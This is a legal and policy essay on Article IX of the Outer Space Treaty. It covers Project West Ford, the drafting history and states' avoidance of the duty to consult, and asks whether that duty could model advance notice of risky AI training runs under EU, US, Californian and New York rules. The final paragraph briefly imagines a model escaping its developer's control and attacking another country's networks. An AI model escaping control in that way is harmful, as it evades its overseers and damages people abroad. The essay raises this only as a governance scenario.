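# The Outer Space Treaty's consultation duty as a model for notice of risky AI experiments

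## What Article IX requires and where it came from

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the basic international agreement on what states may do in space, obliges a state to consult others before going ahead with an experiment that might interfere with their work there. Few treaties require a warning before an experiment, which makes the article a possible model for artificial intelligence, since some AI experiments could also harm people in countries that had no part in them. An AI model that can help someone build a biological weapon, or break into computer networks without a human guiding it, endangers people far beyond the country where a company trained it. The danger may begin with the training run, the computation that produces the model, which often takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. It may also begin later, when the company experiments with the model internally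 or releases it. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Some AI laws already set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies to a model or training run.

### Project West Ford

The duty to consult grew out of Project West Ford, a US Air Force experiment of the early 1960s. Long-distance military radio then bounced off the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, and an American nuclear test in August 1958 blacked out radio over the Pacific for several hours. Two engineers, Walter Morrow of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harold Meyer of the firm Ramo-Wooldridge, proposed a substitute that an enemy could neither jam nor easily destroy. They wanted to scatter hundreds of millions of hair-thin copper needles into a belt around the Earth, roughly 3,600 km up. Each needle would be a dipole,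 a tiny antenna cut to reflect microwaves of a particular wavelength. *'Setting Fire to the Last Forest'* (Barentine, 2025) gives a full history of the project.

Astronomers feared that the belt would scatter radio noise into their telescopes, brighten the night sky and spoil the view from the space telescopes they hoped to have by the end of the decade. Many accepted that one thin, short-lived belt would do little damage, but they worried more that its success would lead to much denser working belts, perhaps one American and one Soviet. The radio astronomer John Findlay, who chaired a committee advising on the project, later recalled the argument over whether to oppose a harmless first test in order to stop its successors or to let it go ahead and measure the effects. A majority preferred to let it go ahead.

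A committee of the Space Science Board, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, recommended in April 1960 that the Air Force end the project, then reversed itself in June. Between the two decisions, according to Barentine, the board's chairman pressured individual members for reasons more political than scientific. Outsiders also could not check all the predictions. William Liller of Harvard, who estimated the belt's effect on optical astronomy, complained that the details of the orbit and the dispensing mechanism were still secret.

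In August 1961 the White House announced that it would plan no further launches until scientists, including foreign ones, had helped evaluate the first. That month the International Astronomical Union went further, appealing to governments to consult it before any launch that might affect astronomy and to hold off until it was "established beyond doubt" that no damage would follow. The Air Force launched 350 million needles anyway on 21 October, but the dispenser failed to spin up as planned and the needles never spread into a belt.

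The failure gave opponents time to organise. Soviet diplomats condemned the project at the United Nations, and according to *The Partnership*, a history of the later Apollo-Soyuz mission, the Soviet negotiator Blagonravov also raised it in talks with the Americans about cooperation in space. Scientists objected too. According to *The Air Force Role in Developing International Space Law* (Terrill 1999), the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a body of the international scientific unions, deplored West Ford and demanded consultation before any repeat. In May 1962 it set up a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments to evaluate proposed experiments and make recommendations.

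Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, responded by promising that the United States would conduct no more such experiments until it had fully analysed "this one", would consult scientists before any further activity of the kind, and would give advance notice of launches. Terrill places the statement before the second launch but gives no date. Its wording would also fit June 1963, a month after that launch, when by Barentine's account Stevenson was defending the project at the UN. The treaty later turned his promise to consult scientists into a duty of states to consult one another.

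The second launch, on 9 May 1963, carried 480 million needles. Astronomers had known about the project for more than two years, but the Space Science Board told observatories only on 3 May that a launch was near, and the public heard on 6 May. This time between 15 and 40 per cent of the needles dispersed, enough for Lincoln Laboratory to send messages via the belt. At the last firm optical sighting, on 18 May, the belt was about 1.6 per cent as bright as the night sky, and it faded after that. Physics Today's *Project West Ford* (1964) reported that the Space Science Board had concluded that the belt interfered with neither optical nor radio astronomy. COSPAR's group agreed. Two astronomers at the Palomar Observatory, Allan Sandage and Charles Kowal, also found the test belt harmless, but calculated that one with a hundred times the payload would at first be four times as bright as the natural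 night sky.

The astronomers who had predicted damage from this experiment were wrong. They may well have been right about the working belts, but communications satellites made those pointless and nobody built one. Edward Purcell, a physicist on the president's science advisory panel, thought many of the objections irrational. But he wrote in 1962 that the project's most significant result would probably be the precedent of examining such a project openly, a year ahead.

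### From a Soviet demand to a treaty clause

Governments, meanwhile, were arguing about whether a country needed others' permission for space experiments. Sterns and Tennen (2010), in *Consideration of 'Heavenly Matters' and the Evolution of Article IX*, trace the clause to a letter of March 1962 in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that experiments which might hinder other countries in space should require prior discussion and an agreement. A Soviet draft declaration later that year also called for both. The United States took nearly the opposite position. In a paper for the March 1962 session of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, quoted by Barentine, the US delegation pointed to its extensive consultation of foreign scientists but denied that "consultation with and approval by other countries are prerequisites" for American activities in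 space.

The text that the committee approved in November 1963 looks like a compromise between these positions. It became paragraph 6 of the General Assembly's Declaration of Legal Principles on outer space. It requires consultation but not agreement, so the Soviet Union got a discussion beforehand and the United States could still go ahead if others objected.

A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, so in June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty. The Soviet draft kept the substance of the declaration's paragraph 6. The American draft had a provision against contaminating celestial bodies but nothing on consultation. Negotiators in Geneva merged the two. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966) covers their discussion on 26 July of a Japanese amendment that would have required any state planning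 a potentially harmful experiment to notify the UN Secretary-General first. The Soviet delegate, Morozov, objected that information would reach the affected states faster if it went to them directly, and that the Soviet Union did not want the Secretary-General to have any part in applying the treaty. As a compromise, Japan proposed letting each state choose either route, but the Soviet Union rejected that too.

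According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate, Morozov, said that states could choose whether to give the Secretary-General general information about their space activities, but must inform the other parties about potentially harmful experiments. He insisted several times that this second duty was compulsory. Sterns and Tennen therefore mislead on the most important point when they describe the Soviet position as favouring "voluntary" disclosure between states. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, also wanted few formal procedures, and warned against any so rigid that they might hinder research. The negotiators considered a central channel for warnings and dropped it, so its absence from Article IX was deliberate.

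The treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. A small change in wording narrowed the clause. Paragraph 6 had protected the activities of "other States", but Article IX protects only those of "other States Parties", meaning states that have joined the treaty.

### The four parts of the article

Article IX opens by requiring states to conduct their activities in space with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of the other parties. The treaty does not define the phrase. Mineiro (2010), in *Article IX's Principle of Due Regard and International Consultations*, interprets it as an obligation to consider other states' rights while planning and carrying out an activity, but only their rights in the peaceful use of space. Listner (2022), in *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, compares it to a duty of care in domestic law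 and suggests asking what a reasonably prudent state would do in the same activity. He concedes that rival powers will seldom agree on what is reasonable.

Article IX also requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of space and celestial bodies, and adverse changes to the Earth's environment from material brought back. Space agencies apply this duty through planetary protection, for instance by keeping microbes from Earth off other worlds. Listner thinks its purpose is to preserve space for scientific study, not to protect nature for its own sake.

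The remaining two parts concern consultation. If a state has "reason to believe" that an activity planned by it or its nationals would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other parties' peaceful activities, it must undertake "appropriate international consultations" before proceeding. Because this includes nationals, the duty falls on the state even when a company or university is planning the experiment. A state that fears interference from someone else's plan may request consultation about it.

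That right to request consultation is weak because nothing in the text obliges a state to accept a request, as the Lebanese delegate, Chammas, pointed out during the drafting. Morozov replied that a treaty has compulsory force, so a state would have to comply, and he called the two provisions "a double guarantee". Mineiro, writing more than forty years later, in effect agreed with Chammas. He found no positive obligation to respond, though one could argue for it from the general principles of cooperation and due regard. A treaty's text counts for more in interpretation than a delegate's assurance, and this text provides only that a state "may request consultation". In practice, a state also has to learn of a plan, and learn enough to see the danger, before it can make a request.

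### When the duty applies

Mineiro gives three conditions for the duty to consult. There must be a planned activity or experiment in outer space, and reason to believe it would cause potentially harmful interference. The interference must also affect other parties' peaceful exploration and use of space.

The duty applies only to planned activities in space, which excludes accidents, since nobody can consult about something they did not intend to do. The treaty does not settle whether an experiment on Earth with effects in space counts as an activity in space. Mineiro's example is a weapon that attacks satellites by disrupting their radio links from the ground. The affected activities must also be peaceful, so if a state had unlawfully put nuclear weapons into orbit, other states would not have to consult it before interfering with them.

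Most of the difficulty in Article IX comes from the words "reason to believe" and "potentially harmful interference". Mineiro sorts interference into interference with observation, with radio signals, and with the movement or operation of spacecraft. It is harder to define how sure a state must be that interference would occur. He reads "reason to believe" as requiring more than a guess but less than certainty. The state must have "knowledge that proves the assertion" that its plan would cause potentially harmful interference. He then asks whether this standard is subjective or objective and, if it is objective, which body applies it. No such body exists, so the state that wants to carry out the experiment has both the responsibility and the authority to decide, with wide latitude to find that it need not consult.

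Listner thinks the threshold is far too low because of the word "potentially". He argues that a duty to consult about harmful interference would apply only when a state could foresee the harm, whereas a duty to consult about *potentially* harmful interference covers any hypothetical contingency. Since nobody can be completely certain that an activity could never obstruct another state's, the duty, on his reading, always applies. He calls this a "hair trigger" and considers it arbitrary and unrealistic in practice, so states are left to decide as a matter of policy when they will consult. His larger argument is that they have quietly exempted military activities from the clause.

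Listner's question leaves out half of the sentence he is interpreting, which imposes the duty only when a state has *reason to believe* that its activity *would* cause such interference. Being able to imagine a collision does not give a state reason to believe that one would happen. But Mineiro's demand for knowledge that proves the interference would occur is hard to reconcile with the word "potentially", as West Ford shows. In September 1961 a presidential science panel under the statistician John Tukey concluded that the United States could go ahead "without danger to science". A government relying on that panel could have honestly said that it had no reason to believe there would be any harmful interference, and so no duty to consult, even though West Ford was the case that gave rise to the duty.

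Mineiro has a partial answer. He reads "potentially" as extending the clause to interference that may or may not prove harmful, and points out that the purpose of West Ford was to find out what the needles would do. A working party of Britain's Royal Society had also reported in 1962 that even the test belt could limit observations with large radio telescopes, though it rated the chance of severe interference as low. Perhaps the most natural reading is that a state needs some evidence of how the interference would occur, but need not show that it would do harm. On any of these readings, though, the state planning the activity decides for itself whether the duty applies.

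### What consultation involves, and what is missing

The treaty does not define "appropriate international consultations" either. Mineiro infers from the article's purpose that the acting state must at least contact the parties whose peaceful activities would suffer the potentially harmful interference and give them enough information to take appropriate action to prevent it. He thinks anything less would make the clause meaningless. He also thinks a state can do this without revealing military secrets, because the other parties need to know only what will help them protect themselves.

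Mineiro's minimum is hard to distinguish from notification, which means telling others what is planned or has happened. Consultation also gives them a chance to respond. Mineiro acknowledges this and describes his minimum as a stop-gap, writing that the spirit of the article calls for more than simple notification. Morozov remarked in 1966 that no consultation could take place without prior notification, so a warning is a necessary part of the duty. The parties have never specified how much discussion must follow, or whether the acting state must answer objections or only hear them.

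The treaty sets no procedure for consulting and no deadline other than "before proceeding". A state could meet that deadline with a telephone call on the eve of a launch, although the call would fail Mineiro's minimum if it left other states no time to protect themselves. The treaty also names no forum, since the Soviet Union refused a role for the Secretary-General and nobody substituted another body. COSPAR's group could evaluate and recommend, but Article IX gives it no part in the process. Article IX also gives other states no veto. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on solar power satellites, describes a firm duty to consult without a power to block. On the same analysis, a refusal to consult at all would open the way to the dispute procedures of the UN Charter.

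Such a remedy comes late, because the experiment has usually taken place by the time anyone can establish a breach. Mineiro notes that the harm from interference is hard to quantify. Separate liability rules apply to physical damage to spacecraft, whether or not the state consulted first. Mineiro expects the political consequences to matter more than the legal remedy, because a state that skips consultation gives its critics a legal argument against it. As of 2010, he knew of no case in which a state had taken a breach of the consultation duty to an international tribunal or to mediation.

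## How states have used and avoided the consultation duty

No state has publicly invoked the duty to consult or the right to request consultation since the treaty entered into force in 1967. In *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, Listner looked for uses of both up to 2022 and found none. In February 2026, Schrogl reported in *“Due Regard” in Outer Space* that states had still never used the right or formally invoked due regard. Schrogl once chaired the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN's committee on peaceful uses of space, where such a request would attract notice. No public record of a request has appeared since that report.

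### Anti-satellite tests

Governments have had many occasions to use the clause, most obviously anti-satellite tests. In a destructive test, a state fires a weapon at a satellite, usually one of its own, and the debris endangers everyone else's. Debris larger than a centimetre can damage or destroy a spacecraft, according to *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Babin, Gensler and Hathaway, 2025). Four states destroyed satellites with missiles between 2007 and 2021.

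| Event | Altitude of impact | Trackable pieces | How long the debris stays in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | about 850 km | 3,527 | centuries, for some pieces |
| United States, 2008 | about 240 km | 174 | 90% gone in two months, the last in 20 months |
| India, 2019 | about 283 km | about 130 | 90% gone in 13 months |
| Russia, 2021 | about 480 km | about 1,500 (early estimate) | years or decades, for many pieces |

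China fired a ground-based missile at one of its own defunct weather satellites on 11 January 2007. The impact produced more than two million fragments, counting pieces too small to track, and in 2013 one of them disabled a Russian satellite. According to Listner, China claimed to have alerted the United States, Japan and others to the coming test, but Japan's reaction casts doubt on this. RFE/RL's *Japan Protests China's Satellite-Killer Test* (2007), published on 19 January, reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary had voiced concern. AFP's *Japan's Abe Charges China Satellite Test Illegal* (2007) reported that by 31 January the prime minister was telling parliament that the test did not comply with the Outer Space Treaty. On 13 February, Japan's disarmament ambassador complained in Geneva that China had not yet given a satisfactory account of the facts or its intentions (Tarui, *Statement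 by H.E. Mr. Sumio Tarui*, 2007). China may have told Japan something, but since Japan was still asking for the facts a month after the test, it was probably not enough to meet Mineiro's minimum, which is information that lets other states protect themselves.

Listner considers whether Japan was trying to use its right to request consultation. If so, it was too late, because the right covers only activities that another state is planning. Tarui did not mention Article IX either. He said only that the test "could be inconsistent" with the treaty once the facts came out, a weaker charge than the prime minister's. Listner adds that Western intelligence agencies probably knew China was planning a test, yet no government requested consultation.

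The United States behaved differently in 2008, when a Navy ship shot down USA-193, a malfunctioning American reconnaissance satellite. The government said the satellite was about to fall to Earth with a load of toxic hydrazine fuel, and it announced the plan well in advance. Any state that feared the debris could have requested consultation before the missile launch, but none did. The announcement was a notification, and Listner does not count it as a use of the duty to consult.

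In 2019 India launched a satellite as a target and destroyed it at low altitude. It assured other countries that the test would leave no long-lasting debris, and at first they said little. They became more critical after learning that the impact had thrown some pieces above 2,000 km, across the orbit of the International Space Station. An Indian official who trusted the assurance could have concluded that India had no reason to believe the test would interfere with anyone, and so no duty to consult. But India had some evidence to the contrary, because debris from the American strike, at an even lower altitude, had taken 20 months to clear.

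Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite weighing about 1,750 kg on 15 November 2021 without consulting anyone under Article IX. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter from the debris. Russia first denied having destroyed the satellite deliberately, then admitted it a day later.

Babin and colleagues argue that all four countries violated the treaty by contaminating space, and cite the consultation clause against Russia in particular. None of the four suffered any repercussions. Governments that objected tried to stop the tests rather than demand warning of them. In April 2022, the United States pledged to conduct no more destructive tests with missiles launched from Earth. That December, 155 states in the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for a ban. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. Only 37 states had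 made the pledge themselves.

### Satellite constellations

In December 2021, China complained to the UN Secretary-General that Starlink satellites operated by the American company SpaceX had twice come dangerously close to China's space station. It cited Article V of the treaty, under which states report dangers to astronauts, rather than Article IX. Listner suspects that China wanted to embarrass the United States without setting a precedent for requests to consult. A simpler explanation is that the close approaches had already happened, and Article IX covers only planned activities. But SpaceX was planning to launch many more satellites, and China could have requested consultation about those.

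Large satellite constellations have also revived the worries behind Project West Ford, because they can interfere with optical and radio astronomy. As of 2022, no state had requested consultation with the United States about this. Only states can request consultation, so astronomers would need a government to take up their case. States have discussed constellations elsewhere, including at an informal meeting of the UN Security Council on 29 December 2025. In Schrogl's view, that discussion only reinforced the positions they already held.

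### Civilian practice and planetary protection

Mineiro wrote in 2010 that state practice had traditionally supported consultation about planned civilian and commercial activities, but offered little support for consultation about military ones. This seems to contradict Listner's finding that states have never used the clause.

Listner and Mineiro are partly counting different things. Listner counts only cases where a state formally invokes Article IX, and he says that even a genuine Chinese warning in 2007 would not have qualified. Mineiro appears to count ordinary coordination between governments, whether or not anyone mentions the treaty. But he gives no example of a civilian consultation, so his claim is weak evidence that states thought Article IX required one. The two agree about military activities, which are the closer parallel to an experiment that a government or company would rather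 keep secret.

States can share information about civilian missions under a separate provision of the treaty, Article XI, which asks them to inform the UN, the public and scientists about their activities as far as is "feasible and practicable". The International Institute of Space Law describes this as a duty of transparency and not strictly a mandatory reporting regime (IISL 2026). The United States has submitted several notices under Article XI since 2024, according to its statement in the UN's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. These notices describe planned activities but do not commit the United States to discussing them.

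States have followed Article IX's ban on harmful contamination much more than its consultation clause. Listner calls the ban the only part of the article with any overt state practice, since states have written planetary protection guidelines and follow them. A space agency can clean its own spacecraft without telling a rival anything about the mission, and it has a selfish reason to do so because microbes from Earth could ruin its own search for life elsewhere. Consultation requires sharing information with rivals and lacks a similar selfish motive. Compliance with the contamination ban is still selective. Babin and colleagues also count anti-satellite debris as harmful contamination, and planetary protection rules did nothing to prevent it.

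### Why states leave the clause alone

Secrecy is the most obvious explanation, but it does not fit every case. A state that consults about a weapons test tells its rivals that the test is coming and may reveal how the weapon works. Asking about another state's test may reveal how the asking state found out, which Listner thinks could be why the United States kept quiet in 2007. Secrecy cannot explain why nobody requested consultation about USA-193, which the United States had announced, or about Starlink, which operates in plain view.

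Fear of setting a precedent explains more of the cases. If the United States consulted about one military activity, other states could cite that when demanding consultation about the next. Listner expects that a rival would use such requests to pry into secret programmes and disrupt them. A state that requests consultation also invites requests about its own activities, which might be why nobody made one about USA-193. This is all inference, however. Listner attributes the lack of consultation to deliberate policy decisions that remain classified, so the main evidence for those decisions is that no consultation took place.

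A state can easily avoid the duty because it judges for itself whether the duty applies to its planned activity. Another state that is worried about the activity can still request consultation, and needs only its own reason for concern.

States may also see little to gain from requesting consultation. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) complain in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the treaty has no real enforcement and no way to settle disputes definitively. Sandler (2025) points out in *Governing Outer Space* that even unanimous COPUOS resolutions are only recommendations, so COPUOS cannot fill the gap. A state needs neither a forum nor Article IX to ask another state a question. Ground Based Space Matters (2020) argues in *Does the Outer Space Treaty Require Countries to Avoid Harmful Interference?* that countries can already call each other to warn or complain, and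 that the article adds little except that the call must come before the activity. Mineiro thought the right to request consultation would be useful mainly for shaming a state that refused to answer. For civilian disputes, this limited benefit probably explains the avoidance of consultation better than secrecy does.

Satellites increasingly avoid collisions automatically, and SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of such manoeuvres in the first half of 2024. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, argues that this leaves no time for the consultation that the treaty's drafters had in mind. He proposes that the automated systems consult one another instantly. Governments could also agree on rules for their satellites in advance instead of discussing each manoeuvre. However, states had already ignored the clause for decades before they had such systems.

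### Has silence created an exemption?

Listner goes further, arguing from this disuse that states may have created a rule of customary international law that exempts national security activities from the consultation clause. A customary rule requires a general and consistent practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law is the reason for what they do. For this exemption, they would have to believe that the law leaves them free not to consult.

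Listner concludes that a consistent practice of not invoking the duty "probably" exists. The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons in orbit about 20 times between 1968 and 1982, and the United States destroyed a satellite in 1985, leaving 285 trackable pieces. Four more destructive events followed from 2007 onward. The acting state never invoked its duty to consult in these cases, and no other state invoked its right to request consultation. Listner adds that the practice of leading space powers carries extra weight in forming a customary rule about space.

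Listner answers only "maybe" when he asks whether states believe that the law exempts them. His one piece of direct evidence is a Russian press interview with Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general who once headed a defence ministry research institute. Dvorkin said that Russia warns the United States before test-firing intercontinental missiles but has no obligation to warn anyone about anti-satellite tests. Listner cautions that Dvorkin may not have been speaking for the government. He nevertheless treats the exemption as binding law, then calls it "notional for the time being" in his conclusion.

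Even if Dvorkin did speak for Russia, his remark would be weak evidence that custom created an exception to Article IX, because he said only that no agreement required a warning. Listner defines custom by quoting an American court ruling that excludes practices states follow merely because they are politically useful. Yet the motives he gives for not consulting, protecting secrets and denying rivals a tool, are political. If those are the real motives, the states' silence is poor evidence that they believed the law excused them from consulting.

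The text also contains no military exception. Mineiro reads Article IX as applying fully to military activities, except where the UN Charter or the law of armed conflict overrides it. Japan did say that China's test might breach the treaty, although it did not cite the consultation clause.

Listner describes how a state could settle whether military activities are exempt from the consultation duty. If it learned that a rival planned a weapons test, it could formally request consultation. Agreeing to consult would badly damage the rival's claim to an exemption. If the rival refused because the test was military, it would have to assert the exemption openly, and other states could then accept or reject it. No state has yet forced a rival to make that choice.

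### Attempts at repair

The European Union tried to add detail to the clause with a draft code of conduct, which states never adopted. States that joined would have notified one another of risky manoeuvres, collisions, break-ups and dangerous re-entries. Any state directly affected by an activity that seemed contrary to the code's core purposes could have requested consultation. But the draft did not specify when a state planning a risky activity had to consult. Mineiro, who assessed the 2010 version, considered this a serious gap that unscrupulous states might exploit. Other proposals he cites set deadlines. One would require 100 hours' notice before a satellite closely approached another. A second would require at least 72 hours' notice before a state aimed a high-power laser into space, if the laser posed a significant risk to an active satellite.

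The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles for exploring the Moon that the United States launched in 2020. They provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations, in which states coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. By the 2026 session of the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee, 61 states had signed the accords, but Russia and China had not. According to Sandler, both claim that the zones violate the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation.

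Guoyu Wang, a legal adviser to China's lunar programme, raised a different objection in 2020, that Article IX expressly obliges states only to consult when they recognise a risk of harmful interference, not to avoid causing it. Ground Based Space Matters makes the same point. The separate duty of due regard might still restrain a state that consulted and then went ahead.

COPUOS set up the Action Team on Lunar Activities Consultation (ATLAC) in 2024. Its mandate, published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), is to recommend ways to improve consultation about lunar activities, possibly including a new international mechanism. Its priority topics include sharing information about all phases of lunar missions and avoiding harmful interference. In April 2026, ten states urged the team to formally discuss a consultation mechanism and test it in tabletop simulations, The Space Review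 (2026) reported. The team should deliver its final report in 2027 or 2028. ATLAC is the most active attempt to improve consultation, but it covers only the Moon, so it would not have applied to any of the anti-satellite tests. Its workplan, ATLAC (2025), also leaves the consultations under Article IX as they are.

Sandler proposes a conference of the parties to the whole treaty, like the annual climate conferences. The parties would meet regularly and agree by consensus on what terms such as "due regard" mean. Under the law of treaties, such agreements can guide interpretation without amending the text, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference may do this. Setting up the conference would require an amendment to the treaty. A majority of the parties would have to accept the amendment, and it would bind only those that did.

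Sandler admits that a single state could block any decision. His draft article is also hard to reconcile with his promise of binding law, because it would let the conference adopt technical standards and guidelines but not add to states' obligations. Clearer definitions would not help much if states avoid consultation to protect secrets or to avoid setting a precedent. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom*, he called the chances of having such a conference within a year "vanishingly slim".

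Schrogl would start with the existing treaty. He wants states to invoke its "due regard" requirement openly, and the International Court of Justice to give an advisory opinion on what the phrase means. An opinion could make it harder for a state to claim that the phrase is meaningless, but it would not be binding, and each state would still decide for itself whether its planned activity requires consultation.

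## Existing notice rules and proposals for advanced AI

No state has ever used the consultation clause, but the Outer Space Treaty as a whole has a good reputation, and some people who want international rules for AI have cited it as an example. In *Lessons from history* (2020), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, addressed sceptics in the AI community who doubted that rival powers could agree even on general principles. She pointed out that the treaty dates from the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. She admired how short it was, and thought the negotiators succeeded because they settled for limited rules instead of waiting until they could predict how the technology would develop.

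The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree, but they reached agreement on Article IX by leaving out definitions, a forum and a veto. Harding calls the treaty's limited nature "a feature and not a flaw". That may be true for getting signatures, but the same limits help explain why Article IX has had so little effect since. Article VI makes states responsible for what non-governmental bodies do in space, contrary to Harding's claim that the treaty does not account for private companies.

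In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Simon Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, reviewed her later book, which describes AI, like space in the mid-twentieth century, as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". He thinks this exaggerates, since neither space nor AI was ever a blank sheet. He also finds space an odd example for someone who wants the public to have more say over AI, because private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk, who dominates the American programme, is also a leading figure in AI.

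Chesterman's point about private interests is a weaker objection to Article IX, which already puts the duty on the state when a company plans the experiment. But a state cannot warn other countries about an experiment it does not know about. Governments know about rocket launches in advance because they conduct or license them, whereas they may not know what companies plan to do when training AI models. Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

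Harding's post and Chesterman's review differ on how much people working on AI can learn from the treaty, but neither mentions Article IX or discusses when one country should have to warn another.

### The argument from existing law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to control dangerous AI. If so, states might not need a new treaty. The paper notes that experts disagree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally agree that the risk is above zero. It then invokes the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, which holds that where harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing it.

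Druzin and colleagues claim that this is a general principle of international law, so it would bind even states that have not signed an AI treaty. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they interpret as requiring states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI now, before anyone can establish how dangerous it is.

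The claim about the precautionary principle is probably the easiest part to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was a principle of general international law.

Even if the argument succeeds, a state could meet its duty to regulate by imposing strict rules on its AI companies, without warning other governments. One could try to extend the argument to cover warnings, since people abroad also have a right to life and their governments can protect them better if they know about a danger. But that would take a further legal step, and the UN's articles on transboundary harm are a more obvious place to look for a duty to warn because they deal directly with notice to affected states.

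The precautionary principle might still help determine when a duty to consult applies. Under a precautionary rule, the US government could not have relied solely on the panel that found Project West Ford safe. It would also have had to consider how severe and lasting the damage would be if the panel were wrong.

### Notice laws in Europe and the United States

The main notice laws in Europe and the United States require companies to inform a regulator, but none requires that regulator to warn a foreign government.

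The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. It uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so the deadline can fall before training has finished. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine companies for breaking it from August 2026.

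The Commission can also demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the company does not need permission to train the model and can continue training while officials read the notice. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a company could arguably train one only for internal use without notifying anyone.

An American company that wants to sell a large model in Europe has to tell the Commission about it, so a foreign authority learns of some American training runs. But this duty depends on where the company does business rather than on who is in danger. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it, but it does not have to. The Act also explicitly excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Listner reads a similar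 exemption into Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the US government about planned training as well as training already under way. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

California has since passed its own law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on a new model no later than the day of its release. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

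SB 53 also covers internal use of models, which matters here because a company may do dangerous things with a model that it never releases. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, so one may well arrive after the experiment is over. California may pass these summaries to the federal government, but the law exempts them from public records requests and makes no provision for telling other countries. Foreign governments can read the published report on a new model at the same time as the public.

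New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers similar developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. New York should therefore learn of most accidents sooner than California, but the deadline does not give it earlier warning of planned experiments. The act does not require anyone to notify a foreign government either.

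The US government also sees some models before release, but only when companies agree. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Another voluntary arrangement followed in 2026.

In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. This was closer to consultation than anything in the laws, because British officials could comment while the company could still make changes. But Britain is a close ally, the companies were willing, and the tests came after training, too late to address any danger from the training run itself.

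### The US-China incident channel

The United States would find it much harder to share such information with China. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and contains only one sentence about the incident channel.

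The American version appeared in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese text. The wording is almost the same, except that the American version refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)". President Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so the term does not limit the dialogue to superhuman systems.

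The two countries had already discussed AI in their September trade talks, shortly before the announcement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that this was the first time AI had been part of that process. The next exchange was due "in" November 2026 according to the Chinese statement and "by" November according to the American one.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency dated 11 November, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had begun work on a new round. Its headline goes further and says that the round had started. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come on 17 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*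 (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, did the same a week later. Neither government seems to have announced an outcome.

Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, which is different from consulting before an experiment. Suppose an American company plans to train a model it expects to be very good at breaking into computer networks. If a duty like Article IX's applied, and the US government had reason to believe the model would endanger Chinese networks, it would have to consult China before training began. China could then ask for safeguards or prepare its defences. With only an incident channel, the United States would have nothing to report until something went wrong, such as the model escaping the company's control and attacking networks. A warning then could still limit the damage, but it would come too late for China to influence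 the experiment.

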